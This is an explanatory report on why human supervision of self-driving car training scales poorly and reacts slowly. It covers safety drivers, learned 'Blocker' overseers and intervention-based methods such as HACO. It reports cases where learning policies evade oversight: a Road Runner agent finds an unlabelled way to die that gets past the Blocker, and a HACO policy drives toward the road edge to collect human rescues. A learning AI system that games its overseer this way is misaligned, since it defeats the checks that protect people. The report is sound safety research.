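# Human oversight of self-driving cars: why it does not scale, why it is often too slow, and what can replace it

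## Self-driving systems, how they learn, and where people supervise them

In a self-driving car, software uses cameras and other sensors to do some or all of the steering, braking and accelerating. Developers have made these cars safe largely by having people watch them and step in when the software errs. These people may sit in the driver's seat, at a desk in another state, or at a computer while the software is still being trained. This oversight is limited because only so many people are available to watch, and because traffic often moves too fast for a person to react in time. Where each limit applies depends on what the software does, how it learned to do it, and when a person can step in.

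### Driver assistance and automated driving

The usual terms for driving automation come from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering standard that defines six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (the system drives wherever a person could). Most of the argument about oversight concerns levels 2 and 4.

Level 2 is driver assistance, though SAE formally calls it "partial driving automation". The system steers and controls speed at the same time, while the human driver must watch the road, recognise hazards and respond to them. The human counts as driving even with feet off the pedals and hands off the wheel, according to the one-page chart in SAE International's *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2021).

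A level 4 automated driving system does the whole driving task, but only within its operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions its makers designed it for. If a component fails, or the car is about to leave that domain, the system itself must bring the car to a minimal risk condition, which is a stable, stopped state. Nobody on board has to watch or be ready to take over, and anyone in the driver's seat is a passenger. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, summarizes level 2 for consumers as "You Drive, You Monitor" and level 4 as "System Drives, You Ride". At level 3, the system drives and the person may stop watching, but must take over when the system requests it.

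The SAE levels describe how driving is divided between the driver and the system, but they don't measure how well either does its part. In SAE's example, a driver who neglects the road while adaptive cruise control keeps the distance to the car in front is still the driver. Likewise, a level 2 system that goes a thousand miles without needing help is still level 2, and its driver still has to watch the road throughout.

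### How a car learns to drive

The driving policy is the part of the software that chooses what the car does. It is a function whose input *s* is the situation as the sensors measure it, and whose output *a* is an action, such as a steering angle and a braking force, or a planned path for the next few seconds. In current systems, neural networks compute most of this function, and training sets their many numerical parameters, θ.

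Imitation learning starts from recordings of people driving. Each recording supplies pairs (*s*, *a*) of a situation and what the driver did in it, and training adjusts θ to bring the policy's output as close as possible to *a*, on average over all the pairs. Nobody has to write down what good driving is. But competent drivers seldom drift towards the kerb, so the recordings contain few examples of steering back from it. A small error can therefore carry the car into situations with no human example to copy, where the policy makes larger errors.

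Reinforcement learning trains the policy with a score instead of examples. At each step *t*, the policy acts, the situation changes, and the training program gives a reward *r*ₜ, such as a positive number for progress or a large negative number for a collision. Training adjusts θ to raise the expected value of the total, Σ γᵗ*r*ₜ, where γ is slightly below 1 so that later rewards count for a little less. The policy improves by trial and error, so in the plain form of this method it has to do dangerous things at least some of the time before it can learn from the score to avoid them.

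That is a strong reason to train in simulation. The robotaxi company Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent Alphabet, once relied heavily on recordings of manual driving, according to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025). It now also runs reinforcement learning in a simulator, where a second model, the Critic, evaluates the driving. For this to work, the simulated traffic has to react. In a replay of a recorded drive, the other cars don't react to what the policy does, so Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls such replays insufficient. Simulation also supplies events that a fleet would almost never meet. Waymo (2026) described a generative model that can produce a tornado or an elephant on request, and reported billions of miles of virtual driving, compared with nearly 200 million driverless miles on real roads.

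It is harder to tell how much of what a policy learns in simulation carries over to the street. Waabi, another developer, gives its simulator a realism score of 99.7%, based on paired tests of the same driving in simulation and in the real world. Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026) notes that other companies share no similar measurement, so the score cannot be compared with theirs.

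### Whether cars learn while they drive

Waymo describes a system in which the cars gather experience and the learning happens elsewhere, though a car could in principle keep adjusting θ as it drives. The Critic identifies poor driving in the fleet's records, and the company generates better alternatives as training data. It then retrains the models and tests them in simulation. The company installs the new version in the cars only after its safety review finds no unreasonable risk. Waymo (2023) already described regular updates of this kind, each sent to the entire fleet after testing.

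Between updates, the policy stays fixed. Engineers call such a model static, and *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) explains that it always produces the same output for the same input. This helps oversight, because testers can examine a version before release and know that the cars will run the same function on the road. It also means that every car running that version shares its faults. Waymo issued a recall in December 2025 to update the software of 3,067 vehicles after its cars had repeatedly passed stopped school buses in Austin, Texas. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US accident investigator, describes another case in January 2026.

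Wayve, a London developer, looks at first like an exception. Tech Brew (2025) reported the company as saying that its model allows vehicles to "learn in real time". Closer descriptions of its cars do not bear out a literal reading:

- Driving Vision News (2026) rode in a test car whose computer ran the models and logged data for offline training.
- The venture firm Eclipse, a Wayve investor, recalls an early prototype that improved from trip to trip because each trip used an updated model, trained on corrections from before.
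- When Wayve brought its model to the United States, the adaptation took 500 hours of American driving data, collected over eight weeks, as ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International reported.

All of this is retraining between drives. The phrase probably refers to the model's ability to cope with unfamiliar surroundings, which a static model can have too.

### Where a person can step in

People can first supervise a self-driving system during training. A supervisor watches the policy practise in a simulator or on a closed track, and can block or replace a dangerous action before it takes effect, which is called an intervention. The supervisor sees the scene and, in some set-ups, the action the policy has just proposed. They can change that one action and, because the intervention is recorded, what the policy learns. A simulation can pause for as long as the designers like, but with a moving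 vehicle the supervisor has to intervene in the moment between one action and the next.

On public roads the supervisor sits in the driver's seat. In a level 2 car this is whoever is driving it. In a test car it is a safety driver, a trained person who watches the system and takes control when needed. Safety drivers are still in use. IoT Insider reported that Wayve's rides through Uber in London carry a licensed driver who supervises the system, and Digital Journal's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026) describes Waymo starting its German tests with specialist drivers at the wheel. A person in this seat sees the road directly and can immediately take full control of the car's motion, but has little time. *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* puts the time between an uneventful drive and a fatal crash at "a handful or two" of seconds, in which the supervisor has to both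 notice the problem and act on it.

A driverless car has nobody in the driver's seat, so human help comes over a data link. In remote assistance, a person elsewhere gives the car information or advice while the automated system keeps driving. One of SAE's examples is a car that has stopped for an object in its lane. The assistant looks through the car's cameras, sees an empty bag, and tells the system that it can drive over it. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), its assistants answer specific requests from the cars rather than watching them continuously, and the system can reject their advice. An assistant sees a question and some views of the scene, and can change the car's plan without steering it. The assistant has as long to answer as the car can safely wait, which may be minutes at the edge of a quiet street and much less in a live traffic lane.

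In remote driving, by contrast, a distant person directly controls the steering, brakes or accelerator. They face the time pressure of a driver in the car, and also latency, the delay while images travel to them and their commands travel back.

People also supervise when they decide whether to release a new version. They look at test results, simulated miles and records of past incidents, and they can refuse the version, send it back for more work, or restrict the roads it may drive on. Waymo says that it combines quantitative evaluation with expert human judgment in each of these decisions. Governments have also begun to set conditions. In June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems, which require manufacturers to demonstrate that a system poses no unreasonable risk and to monitor its performance after deployment (UN News, *New global rules clear the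 road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). Reviewers can take days or weeks over a decision that affects every car in the fleet, but they cannot use it to intervene at a particular moment while a car is driving.

### Scale and time

For each of these arrangements, we can ask whether the human work grows with the driving and whether the person can act before harm occurs. If a fleet drives *M* miles in a week and each mile takes *h* hours of human attention, the work comes to *h* × *M* hours, so the fleet can grow tenfold without ten times the staff only if *h* falls. Supervision can prevent harm only if the time a supervisor needs to notice, decide and act, plus any latency, is shorter than the time between the first sign of danger and the harm.

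Having too few supervisors and reacting too slowly are separate problems. If a driverless car has stopped safely at a confusing set of roadworks and is waiting for advice, a two-minute wait delays the passenger and hurts nobody. But if a thousand cars stop in the same hour, there must be enough people to answer all of them. Speed is the problem when a child steps out from between parked vehicles, fifteen metres ahead of a test car travelling at 30 miles an hour. The car covers that distance in a little over a second. A safety driver is already watching only this car, so adding more people would not give the driver more time to react.

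Driverless services are now large enough to make scaling human oversight a practical problem. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) cites state data showing that Waymo's cars gave 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) reports that the company had roughly 4,000 cars in October and reportedly wants 20,000 by the end of 2027. In February 2026, with a fleet of 3,000, Waymo was driving over four million miles a week. At an assumed average of 20 miles an hour, that is about 200,000 hours on the road, so one watcher per car would require roughly 5,000 safety drivers working 40 hours a week. The company had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any one time.

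A private car with driver assistance avoids this staffing problem because its driver is already on board and unpaid, but the driver may still react too slowly. The workload for release approval depends mainly on how many new versions and new cities need a decision, and reviewers don't have to react in traffic. Having people block dangerous actions during training can run into both limits. A policy may take millions of actions before it drives well, and someone has to watch each one that might be dangerous. Outside a simulator, that person has only a moment to stop it.

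## What it costs to have a person block every dangerous action in training

The argument that people cannot supervise a learning car by hand for long has four steps:

1. A system that learns by trial and error discovers that an action is dangerous only by trying it, or something very like it.
2. Some dangerous actions, such as driving into a pedestrian, are unacceptable even once, so somebody must block them from the first minute of training.
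3. Nobody can tell when the next one will come, so that person has to watch constantly.
4. Learning takes far more actions than anyone can watch.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) notes that a learning system may need to try too many actions for people to check, or act too fast for people to judge. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) gave the first clear statement of the whole argument in *Trial without Error*. They also built a system in which a person blocks dangerous actions during training, ran it on three video games, and estimated how much human time it would need on harder ones.

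### Why learning by trial needs errors

Until a policy has driven at a pedestrian and been penalized, nothing in its training distinguishes that action from any other it has not tried. In *Q&A with William Saunders* (2020), Saunders explained that a car learning this way would have to run someone over and take the penalty "a large number of times". To give a sense of the numbers, a simulated walking robot in *SafeExplorer* (2026) fell 17,723 times in 2 million steps of practice at recovering from trouble. On a physical robot, those steps would have taken about 28 hours, with a fall about every six seconds.

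Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, studied the theoretical extreme of this, a learner guaranteed to eventually act as well as possible in any environment that a computer could simulate. Such a learner has to keep trying everything, because the best course may lie behind something it has not yet tried. They proved that, unless the world offers near-perfect rewards for ever, the learner ends up either destroyed or so limited that it can no longer reach a situation that could destroy it. The theorem settles nothing about cars, which only have to drive well on roads, but it does explain why so much of the theory assumes that a learner can recover from every mistake, which is not true of a fatal crash.

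The first step is weaker for a learner that uses a model of the world to predict what its actions will do. Saunders and colleagues compare such a learner to a chemist, who avoids certain chemicals even if no one has ever touched them. Their argument concerns "model-free" learning, in which the policy learns only from its history of situations, actions and rewards.

### A human overseer for three Atari games

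Saunders and colleagues put a person between the policy and the game. At each step, the person sees the situation and the action the policy proposes, and lets the action through unless it is catastrophic. If it is, the person substitutes a safe action and gives the policy a penalty instead of the usual reward. Saunders and colleagues define a catastrophic action as one that is unacceptable under any circumstances. For a car that is still learning, hitting someone would be catastrophic, but driving too slowly would not.

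The program stores every pair (*s*, *a*) with a label that records whether the person blocked it. Once there are enough examples, the researchers pause the game and train a neural network, the Blocker, to predict the label. This learned overseer then takes over the blocking, and the person stops watching. The Blocker scores each proposed action and blocks those that score above a threshold. Saunders and colleagues chose the threshold so that the Blocker would miss as few catastrophes as possible, even if it also stopped some safe actions.

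Losing at Atari does no real harm, so the researchers chose certain outcomes to count as catastrophic in the experiment. In Pong, the paddle must not go near the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, the player must not shoot its own defensive barriers. In Road Runner, the player must not lose a life on the first level, which mostly means staying away from the Coyote that chases it. Two of the researchers watched for about 4.5 hours, with the game slowed down so that they could keep up. The Blocker then took over for 12 to 24 hours at full speed.

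Without oversight, the policies caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game, but with it they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. The Pong Blocker also worked on new policies, including one that the researchers had trained to seek out the forbidden zone. In Road Runner, oversight cut the death rate fiftyfold, from one death in 200 frames to one in 10,000, but did not achieve the goal of zero deaths.

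In Road Runner, a player that dies at the right moment repeats the first level, where it can earn more points than on the second. An early Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this. After 16 million frames, the policy found another way, which was to run along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the Coyote. No human had labelled anything similar, and the death rate rose almost to what it would have been with no overseer. A policy that explores at random and learns from whatever earns reward is in effect searching for dangerous actions that the overseer fails to block.

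Some of the Blocker's failures came from mistakes in the human labels. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 frames of training data, and the retrained Blocker let through a twentieth as many deaths. Later evidence also suggests that a person's replacement action is often no better than the one it replaces. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people supervised simulated robot arms, and their action was better than the robot's own in only 52% to 70% of corrections, depending on the person. They were mostly helping a robot that had stopped making progress, which takes more skill than spotting a paddle near the edge of a screen, but steering a car out of trouble also takes skill.

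### Why a penalty was not enough

Letting the policy make mistakes and punishing them heavily would require much less human labor. Saunders and colleagues tried this as a comparison. After an initial period of human blocking, nobody stopped the policy, but it still received a penalty for each catastrophe. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than anything the policy could gain in the rest of a game, so a catastrophe could never increase its total reward. The catastrophe rate fell but levelled off above zero.

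The cause in Pong was catastrophic forgetting. A neural network uses the same parameters for every situation, so an update that improves its output in one situation can worsen it in another. While a policy is still making a certain mistake, its training data contain plenty of examples of the mistake being penalised. Once it has learned to avoid the mistake, the new data contain no such examples, and thousands of further updates change the parameters without anything to preserve what it learned. Eventually the policy tries the action again, is penalised, and relearns to avoid it. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, named this cycle after Sisyphus, who had to push a boulder up a hill again and again for ever. They pointed out that a self-driving car trained this way would have to hit pedestrians every so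 often to keep remembering to avoid them.

Saunders and colleagues checked the explanation by counting how often a policy that had already mastered Pong still attempted a catastrophe with the Blocker in place. While the policy kept learning, it made about 12 attempts per thousand games. A version that always took its top-rated action made 79, so randomness in the policy's choices did not explain the attempts. With learning switched off, the policy that chose partly at random made 3 attempts per thousand games, and the version that always took its top-rated action made 0. In the policy that kept learning, the probability of choosing a catastrophic action fluctuated between one in a billion and 0.3.

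Lipton and colleagues proposed a separate "fear model", which predicts whether a catastrophe is a few steps away and lowers the value of actions that lead there. It keeps its examples of danger permanently, but they come from catastrophes that have already happened, so it can help prevent later collisions with pedestrians but not the first.

For cars, forgetting is mainly a danger during retraining, because the policy stays fixed between updates. Each new round of reinforcement learning can make the policy worse at something an earlier version did well, so the overseer has to keep watching for as long as learning continues.

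### Counting the hours

The human cost is the time it takes to collect enough examples to train the Blocker. Saunders and colleagues write it as

*C* = *t* × *ρ* × *N*

where *t* is the time a person needs for one observation, *N* is the number of catastrophic actions the Blocker has to see, and *ρ* (rho) is the number of observations that go by for each catastrophic one. In Pong, *t* was 0.8 seconds, *ρ* was 166 and *N* was 120. That comes to about 16,000 seconds, or a little under four and a half hours.

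Overseeing Pong took little time because an untrained policy constantly heads for the forbidden zone. After 200,000 frames the policy had mostly learned to stay out, and *ρ* had risen to around 100,000. If the researchers had started with a policy this careful, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days of watching around the clock. A better learner therefore makes the overseer's job longer, because the person has to watch everything that happens between mistakes.

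Harder games take longer to oversee. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player can walk off ledges in many different rooms, and the learning programs of 2017 could need 100 million frames to reach all of them. Saunders and colleagues estimated that a person would have to watch for a year or more. At Pong's pace of 0.8 seconds a frame, the job would take two and a half years around the clock, or eleven years of 40-hour weeks.

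Some of this cost depends on how the researchers arrange the practice. In Space Invaders, the policy found that it could avoid penalties by hiding to the left of the first barrier, so for many games it never went near the other two. Waiting for it to come out would have taken an estimated 70 hours. The researchers started some games with the player in the centre or on the right, and finished within the usual few hours. A 2018 conference version, also called *Trial without Error*, gives the saving for that game: Saunders and colleagues spent four hours labelling about 40,000 frames, and estimated 125 hours for all 5 million frames of training. (The two figures agree only if the longer estimate counts four frames as one decision, which is how the program played.)

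### The same sum for a car

For driving, the formula is simpler in miles. If a dangerous moment comes once every *d* miles, the car averages *v* miles an hour, and the learned overseer needs *N* examples, a person must watch for *d* × *N* / *v* hours.

These numbers are only illustrative, because the inputs are largely guesswork. Suppose a dangerous moment comes once per 10,000 miles and the overseer needs 10,000 examples. Collecting them would take 100 million miles of driving. At 30 miles an hour, that is 3.3 million hours, or about 1,700 working years of 2,000 hours each.

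California's records offer a rough check on the figure of 10,000 miles. Companies that test there must report each time a safety driver takes over because of a technical failure or other concern. Consumer Watchdog, in *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go 700 Miles*, calculated the averages for 2025. Nuro, a developer working with Uber, had one takeover per 646 miles, Waymo one per 19,234, and Zoox, another robotaxi company, one per 60,682. Many takeovers are precautions, so dangerous moments are presumably rarer. The companies test in different places and conditions, and the California DMV, in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026), warns that the reports are not designed for comparing them. The averages still show that *d* can vary widely.

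| Assumptions | Miles | Hours of watching | Working years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One danger per 10,000 miles, 10,000 examples, 30 mph | 100 million | 3.3 million | 1,700 |
| Same, at 20 mph | 100 million | 5 million | 2,500 |
| Same, but 120 examples, as in Pong | 1.2 million | 40,000 | 20 |
| Same, but one danger per 646 miles | 6.5 million | 215,000 | 110 |
| Same, but one danger per 60,682 miles | 607 million | 20 million | 10,000 |

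Each quantity enters the formula as a plain factor, so doubling *d* has the same effect as doubling *N*, but some estimates are less certain than others. The average speed cannot be wrong by much more than a factor of two or three. The number of examples could be wrong by a factor of a hundred, and nobody knows how many a driving overseer would need. The rate of dangerous moments matters most. In Pong, the person watched for a little over two minutes per example, while the car would require 333 hours. In total, the car needs about 750,000 times as much watching as Pong, with a factor of 9,000 coming from the rarity of danger and only 83 from the larger number of examples.

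The rate also gets worse as the car gets better. Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, describe this as a general obstacle to learning from driving data. In some perception tasks, ordinary examples outnumber safety-critical ones by more than a million to one, while the usual methods for rebalancing data can handle about a thousand to one. They also proved that if critical moments make up a fraction *p* of the data, and the network learns nothing about them from ordinary driving, then the variance (noise) of each training update is at least 1/*p* times what it would be if training used only the critical moments. Collecting more ordinary miles is therefore a very slow way to learn about danger, whether or not a person is watching.

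At an assumed $60,000 per person per year, 1,700 working years would cost about $100 million, which a large developer could pay. It might have to pay most of that only once, because a learned overseer can work with more than one policy. But the work becomes infeasible when the examples have to cover particular kinds of danger. If 100 of them must show something that happens once in 10 million miles, those alone require a billion miles of driving, or nearly 17,000 working years, and a car will face more than one danger of that kind.

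Supervised miles are also scarce. Companies with California testing permits drove a combined total of a little over 9 million test miles in a year, so 100 million would take them about eleven years. Waymo's driverless fleet drives more than four million miles a week and would reach 100 million in under six months, but it has nobody on board to block a dangerous action.

### The street does not slow down

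Even with unlimited labour, a person can block dangerous actions only if the environment moves slowly enough for them to intervene. Saunders and colleagues identified this as a separate condition and met it by slowing the games down. Their overseers took 0.8 seconds over a single frame of Pong, and in that time a car at 30 miles an hour travels almost 11 metres. Even in a simulator, waiting for the overseer can make learning too slow to be useful. In the 2020 interview, Saunders gave safety drivers in self-driving cars as an example of people who may struggle to notice a problem and intervene in time, and the evidence on human reaction times supports this.

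The experiment was also easier to oversee than driving. Saunders and colleagues chose only catastrophes that the player could avert by changing course at the last moment, so the overseer needed no foresight or skill at the game. They note that only some car accidents are like this. If a car enters an icy bend too fast, steering or braking in the bend will not save it. The overseer would have had to make the car slow down a hundred metres earlier, when nothing yet looked wrong.

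### How far the argument applies to self-driving cars

Most of the dangerous practice can happen in simulation instead of on real roads. In 2017, Saunders and colleagues doubted that simulation could remove the need for blocking, because people's reactions to a machine are hard to simulate and safety matters most in tasks that involve people. Developers have since moved much of the trial and error into simulators. The policy in *DriveZero* (2026) learned by self-play, in which copies of a policy practise against one another in simulated traffic. Recorded drives supplied the starting scenes and destinations, but the policy never copied a human driver. It then drove a small fleet of real vehicles, including on a crowded city road. This demonstration does not establish an accident rate, but it shows that a policy can make its worst mistakes in simulation, where they can't hurt anyone. A person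 is then needed only to block mistakes caused by differences between the simulator and real roads.

A car does not have to start from nothing either, although learning simple driving from nothing takes little training. In *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2018), a real car from Wayve began with random parameters and learned to follow a lane in a handful of practice runs. Its reward was the distance it covered before the safety driver took control. *From Learning to Mastery* (2025) describes a vehicle that behaved almost at random for its first 10,000 steps, with frequent human takeovers, and completed its training route without help by step 80,000. A person can easily supervise that much training. But these cars learned basic control, where mistakes happen every few moments and a single route provides enough examples. They did not have to learn about dangers that occur once in 10,000 miles.

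The more common way to avoid starting with an untrained system is to have it imitate human drivers first. This removes crude early mistakes, but Saunders and colleagues warn that any difference between the system and the human it copies can still be dangerous, and that later reinforcement learning can bring bad behaviour back. Imitation also means a person must watch for longer to collect each example of a dangerous action, because a careful system attempts fewer of them. For the same reason, overseeing a careful Pong player would have taken 110 days.

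The demand that somebody block every error is the easiest to relax, because most errors do little harm. In *FastRLAP* (Stachowicz, Bhorkar and colleagues, 2023), a small radio-controlled car practised on real courses without human intervention. It hit things, recovered, and learned to drive fast in under 20 minutes. Amodei and colleagues (2016) had described the principle that a system can explore freely wherever it could recover from even its worst action, as a small drone could when flying well above the ground. *UniIntervene* (2026) suggests that when people supervise robots learning to handle objects, the main problem is slow, unproductive exploration rather than catastrophe. That is probably true of a robot arm at a bench. A full-sized car driving slowly on an empty track is in a similar position, but it cannot learn there how pedestrians behave. The errors that remain for a human to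 block are the rare, irreversible ones that make *d* so large.

The need for constant watching remains, and it has been harder to remove. According to *UniIntervene++* (2026), methods that learn from human interventions still generally rely on the operator to monitor the robot, decide when to step in and work out the correction. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Liu et al., 2026) calls this a "human bottleneck" because fatigue and cost limit how long training can run. Counting takeovers can hide the problem. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) points out that takeovers may become rarer while total human work grows, because people spend more time on demonstrations, labels, audits and approvals.

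Alternatively, the learner can ask for help when it needs it. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, studied when this can be safe. In their model, a learner either acts or asks a mentor what to do in each of a series of situations. Its score is the probability of avoiding catastrophe throughout the series, so a single bad action can ruin the score. They assume that the mentor's action in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. Even so, they proved that in the worst case a learner whose questions become rare is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even when the mentor could have avoided it every time.

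The worst case involves a mentor whose behaviour follows no pattern the learner could pick up. If the mentor's behaviour belongs to a known and learnable class, a fairly simple algorithm can provably do almost as well as the mentor while the rate of questions falls towards zero. Whether good driving belongs to such a class is an open question. The mentor in this model can also take as long as necessary to answer. A moving car would have to recognise an unfamiliar situation early and, as Amodei and colleagues noted of such schemes in general, find something safe to do while it waits.

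## Training methods that need less human attention

A safety driver who takes the wheel for ten seconds in an hour still has to watch for the whole hour, so the supervision takes an hour of labour. Since 2010, researchers have developed many ways for a policy to learn more from each human correction, and they usually report how much less the person had to intervene. Less intervention saves little labour unless the person can also look away between interventions or supervise several learners at once.

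### Who decides when the human acts

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) describes how quickly small errors can multiply in a policy that only imitates recorded driving. If the policy errs with probability ε per decision in the situations the expert met, it can make as many as *T*²ε errors on average over *T* decisions, instead of *T*ε. At five decisions a second, a ten-minute drive has 3,000 decisions. With ε at 1 in 10,000, the expected number of errors is 0.3 if errors don't lead to further errors, and up to 900 if they do.

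Ross and colleagues' remedy is DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). The policy drives, the expert labels every situation the policy reached with the action the expert would have taken, and the policy trains again on all the data so far. A preset schedule determines when the expert's action takes effect. In the simplest version, which often worked best, the expert drives the first round and the policy drives all the others. They tested DAgger on a racing game in which the kart could fall off the track. A policy that learned only from the expert's own laps kept falling off, however many laps it trained on. With DAgger, the policy stopped falling off altogether after 15 rounds of about one lap each.

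The method guarantees that the total penalty for bad driving grows only in proportion to *u* × *T* × ε, where *u* is the most that one error can add to the penalty if the expert takes over immediately. In the game, *u* is small because the program puts a fallen kart back on the track. If an error can cause a fatal crash, *u* can be as large as the penalty for the whole remaining drive, and the guarantee is no better than for plain imitation.

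DAgger removes the time pressure on the person. *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems* (Goecks, Gremillion and colleagues, 2018) describes an earlier drone project in which the person labelled each flight afterwards, from a slowed-down video. But that person never controlled the drone, so nobody could stop it from crashing. With DAgger, the person also has to label everything, including long stretches in which the policy did nothing wrong.

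*HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) instead lets the human decide when to take over ("HG" stands for human-gated). The person watches the policy drive, takes over when the car gets into an unsafe situation, and keeps full control until handing it back. Only these recoveries become new training data. The method was designed this way partly because people steer worse when control switches back and forth, since the car seems to respond late and they overcorrect.

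Kelly and colleagues tested HG-DAgger on a real car weaving between simulated parked cars. Over roughly a kilometre of driving, the HG-DAgger policy had no collisions and never left the road. The DAgger policy had one collision and left the road once, and plain imitation had one collision and left the road six times. Kelly and colleagues warn that this is too little driving to be statistically meaningful. The experiment needed more human supervision than an ordinary test drive, because a safety driver monitored the car while a second person taught it using an extra steering wheel. In a footnote, they add that the method does not suit tasks in which the expert cannot quickly recognise and react to danger.

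Kelly and colleagues also used the interventions to set a threshold for disagreement among the neural networks that made up the policy. They recorded how much the networks' outputs disagreed each time the person took over, then averaged the last quarter of these readings. In simulation, cars that started in situations above the threshold had 12 times as many collisions per metre as cars that started below it. A car could use a signal like this to alert a person who isn't watching the road.

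In *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021), the robot decides when to request help. It does so when its estimate of either novelty or risk is too high. Novelty is how much the networks' outputs differ, and risk is one minus the estimated chance that the robot will complete its task. The supervisor sets a budget for requests, such as 1% of time steps, and the program sets each threshold so that only 1% of past situations exceeded it.

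People can spend less time watching robots that request help. In a study with ten participants, each person supervised three simulated robot arms that were threading rings over pegs. With ThriftyDAgger, participants played a card-matching game until a robot requested help, and the robots completed 9.2 tasks per session. With HG-DAgger, participants had to watch all three robots and could not play, and the robots completed 5.1 tasks per session.

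Longer interventions offset some of the saved effort. In a separate experiment with one robot, the person performed about 44 actions per training attempt, compared with 20 under HG-DAgger. The robots in the three-robot study also waited an average of 26 time steps for help, which may be unsafe for a car in traffic, though it is harmless for an arm holding a ring.

A robot that requests help must also do so before every serious error. After training, the single robot succeeded in 73 of 100 attempts alone and in 20 of 20 with help on request, but a system that failed one time in ten would have about a 12% chance of succeeding 20 times in a row. Networks that learned from the same human data can also agree on a wrong action, and measuring their disagreement would not reveal the error.

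### Human-AI Copilot Optimization

Li, Peng and Zhou (2022), in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, went back to a human who decides when to step in, but penalised the policy for needing the help. In their method, HACO, a person sits at a steering wheel and pedals connected to a driving simulator. At each step the policy proposes an action *a*ₙ, and the person either accepts it or overrides it with their own action *a*ₕ. The simulator then carries out

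*â* = *I* × *a*ₕ + (1 − *I*) × *a*ₙ

where *I* is 1 if the person intervenes and 0 if not.

HACO trains the policy using a value function *Q*(*s*, *a*), which estimates how good action *a* is in situation *s*. It builds this function from the person's interventions alone, with no reward for progress or penalty for crashing. Whenever the person overrides the policy, training raises the value of the person's action, *Q*(*s*, *a*ₕ), and lowers the value of the policy's action, *Q*(*s*, *a*ₙ). A second update passes these values back to earlier steps by moving the value of each executed action towards the discounted value of the action the policy would take next. The policy also gets a bonus for varying its actions, so that it explores whatever the person allows.

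This value function has a flaw. It describes how well the policy and the person drive together, so an action that leads to a rescue can look like a good one. HACO therefore charges the policy a cost at the first step of each intervention:

*C* = 1 − (*a*ₙ · *a*ₕ) / (‖*a*ₙ‖ ‖*a*ₕ‖)

Each action can be drawn as an arrow, with steering along one axis and acceleration or braking along the other. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the policy's arrow and the person's. The cost is 0 if the arrows point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles, and 2 if they are opposite. Another value function estimates the total future cost, and the policy learns to maximise *Q* minus that total. When Li and colleagues removed the cost, the policy drove straight towards the edge of the road, where the person had always rescued it, and completed none of its test drives.

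A fixed penalty of 1 per intervention, though simpler, works poorly because people react too slowly. The training sessions ran at about ten steps a second, so a person who takes half a second to react intervenes about five steps after the mistake. By then the policy may already be correcting itself, and the penalty would discourage the correction. With a fixed penalty, the policy learned to stay at its starting point. The cosine penalty reduces this problem because it is almost zero when the policy is already braking and steering like the person. But it does not identify the step where the mistake happened, and it ignores how strong an action is. A policy that brakes gently when the person brakes hard receives no penalty, although the difference could determine whether the car stops in time.

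Li and colleagues trained the policies on 50 simulated road layouts with traffic and obstacles, and tested them without human help on 50 others.

| Method | Training steps | Collisions in training | Test drives completed | Collisions per test drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human driver | – | – | 98% | 0.16 |
| HACO | 30,000 | 30 | 83% | 0.79 |
| Reinforcement learning (SAC) | 1 million | 2,770 | 82% | 0.73 |
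| Reinforcement learning (PPO) | 1 million | 24,340 | 69% | 3.41 |
| Plain imitation | 36,000 | – | 1% | 1.00 |
| HG-DAgger | 50,000 | 38 | 4% | 2.38 |
| Intervention Weighted Regression | 50,000 | 77 | 64% | 3.39 |

SAC and PPO are standard learning algorithms, here with an added penalty for collisions. Intervention Weighted Regression is related to HG-DAgger and gives extra weight to human corrections. One person supervised each run. The researchers ran HACO three times but the other two human-supervised methods only once, so the differences among these three methods are uncertain.

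HACO performed about as well as reinforcement learning with far less data. The person drove for about 28% of the nearly 50-minute session (8,316 of 30,000 steps) and intervened less as the policy improved. But they had to watch the whole time with their hands on the wheel, and the car still collided about every 100 seconds. When the person intervened less often and for longer at a time, the policy completed only 40% of its test drives.

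All of these experiments ran in simulators, where SAC's 2,770 collisions hurt nobody and SAC needed no human. HACO's advantage in a simulator is that it learns faster. In a second simulator, CARLA, it completed 35% of drives after 8,000 steps, about ten minutes of training, while PPO needed 500,000 steps to do as well. HACO's safety advantage would matter on a real car, but its trained policy is far from ready for one, with 0.79 collisions per drive, about five times the human driver's rate. The HACO policies also drove slowly and yielded too often, probably because people usually rescue a car by slowing it down.

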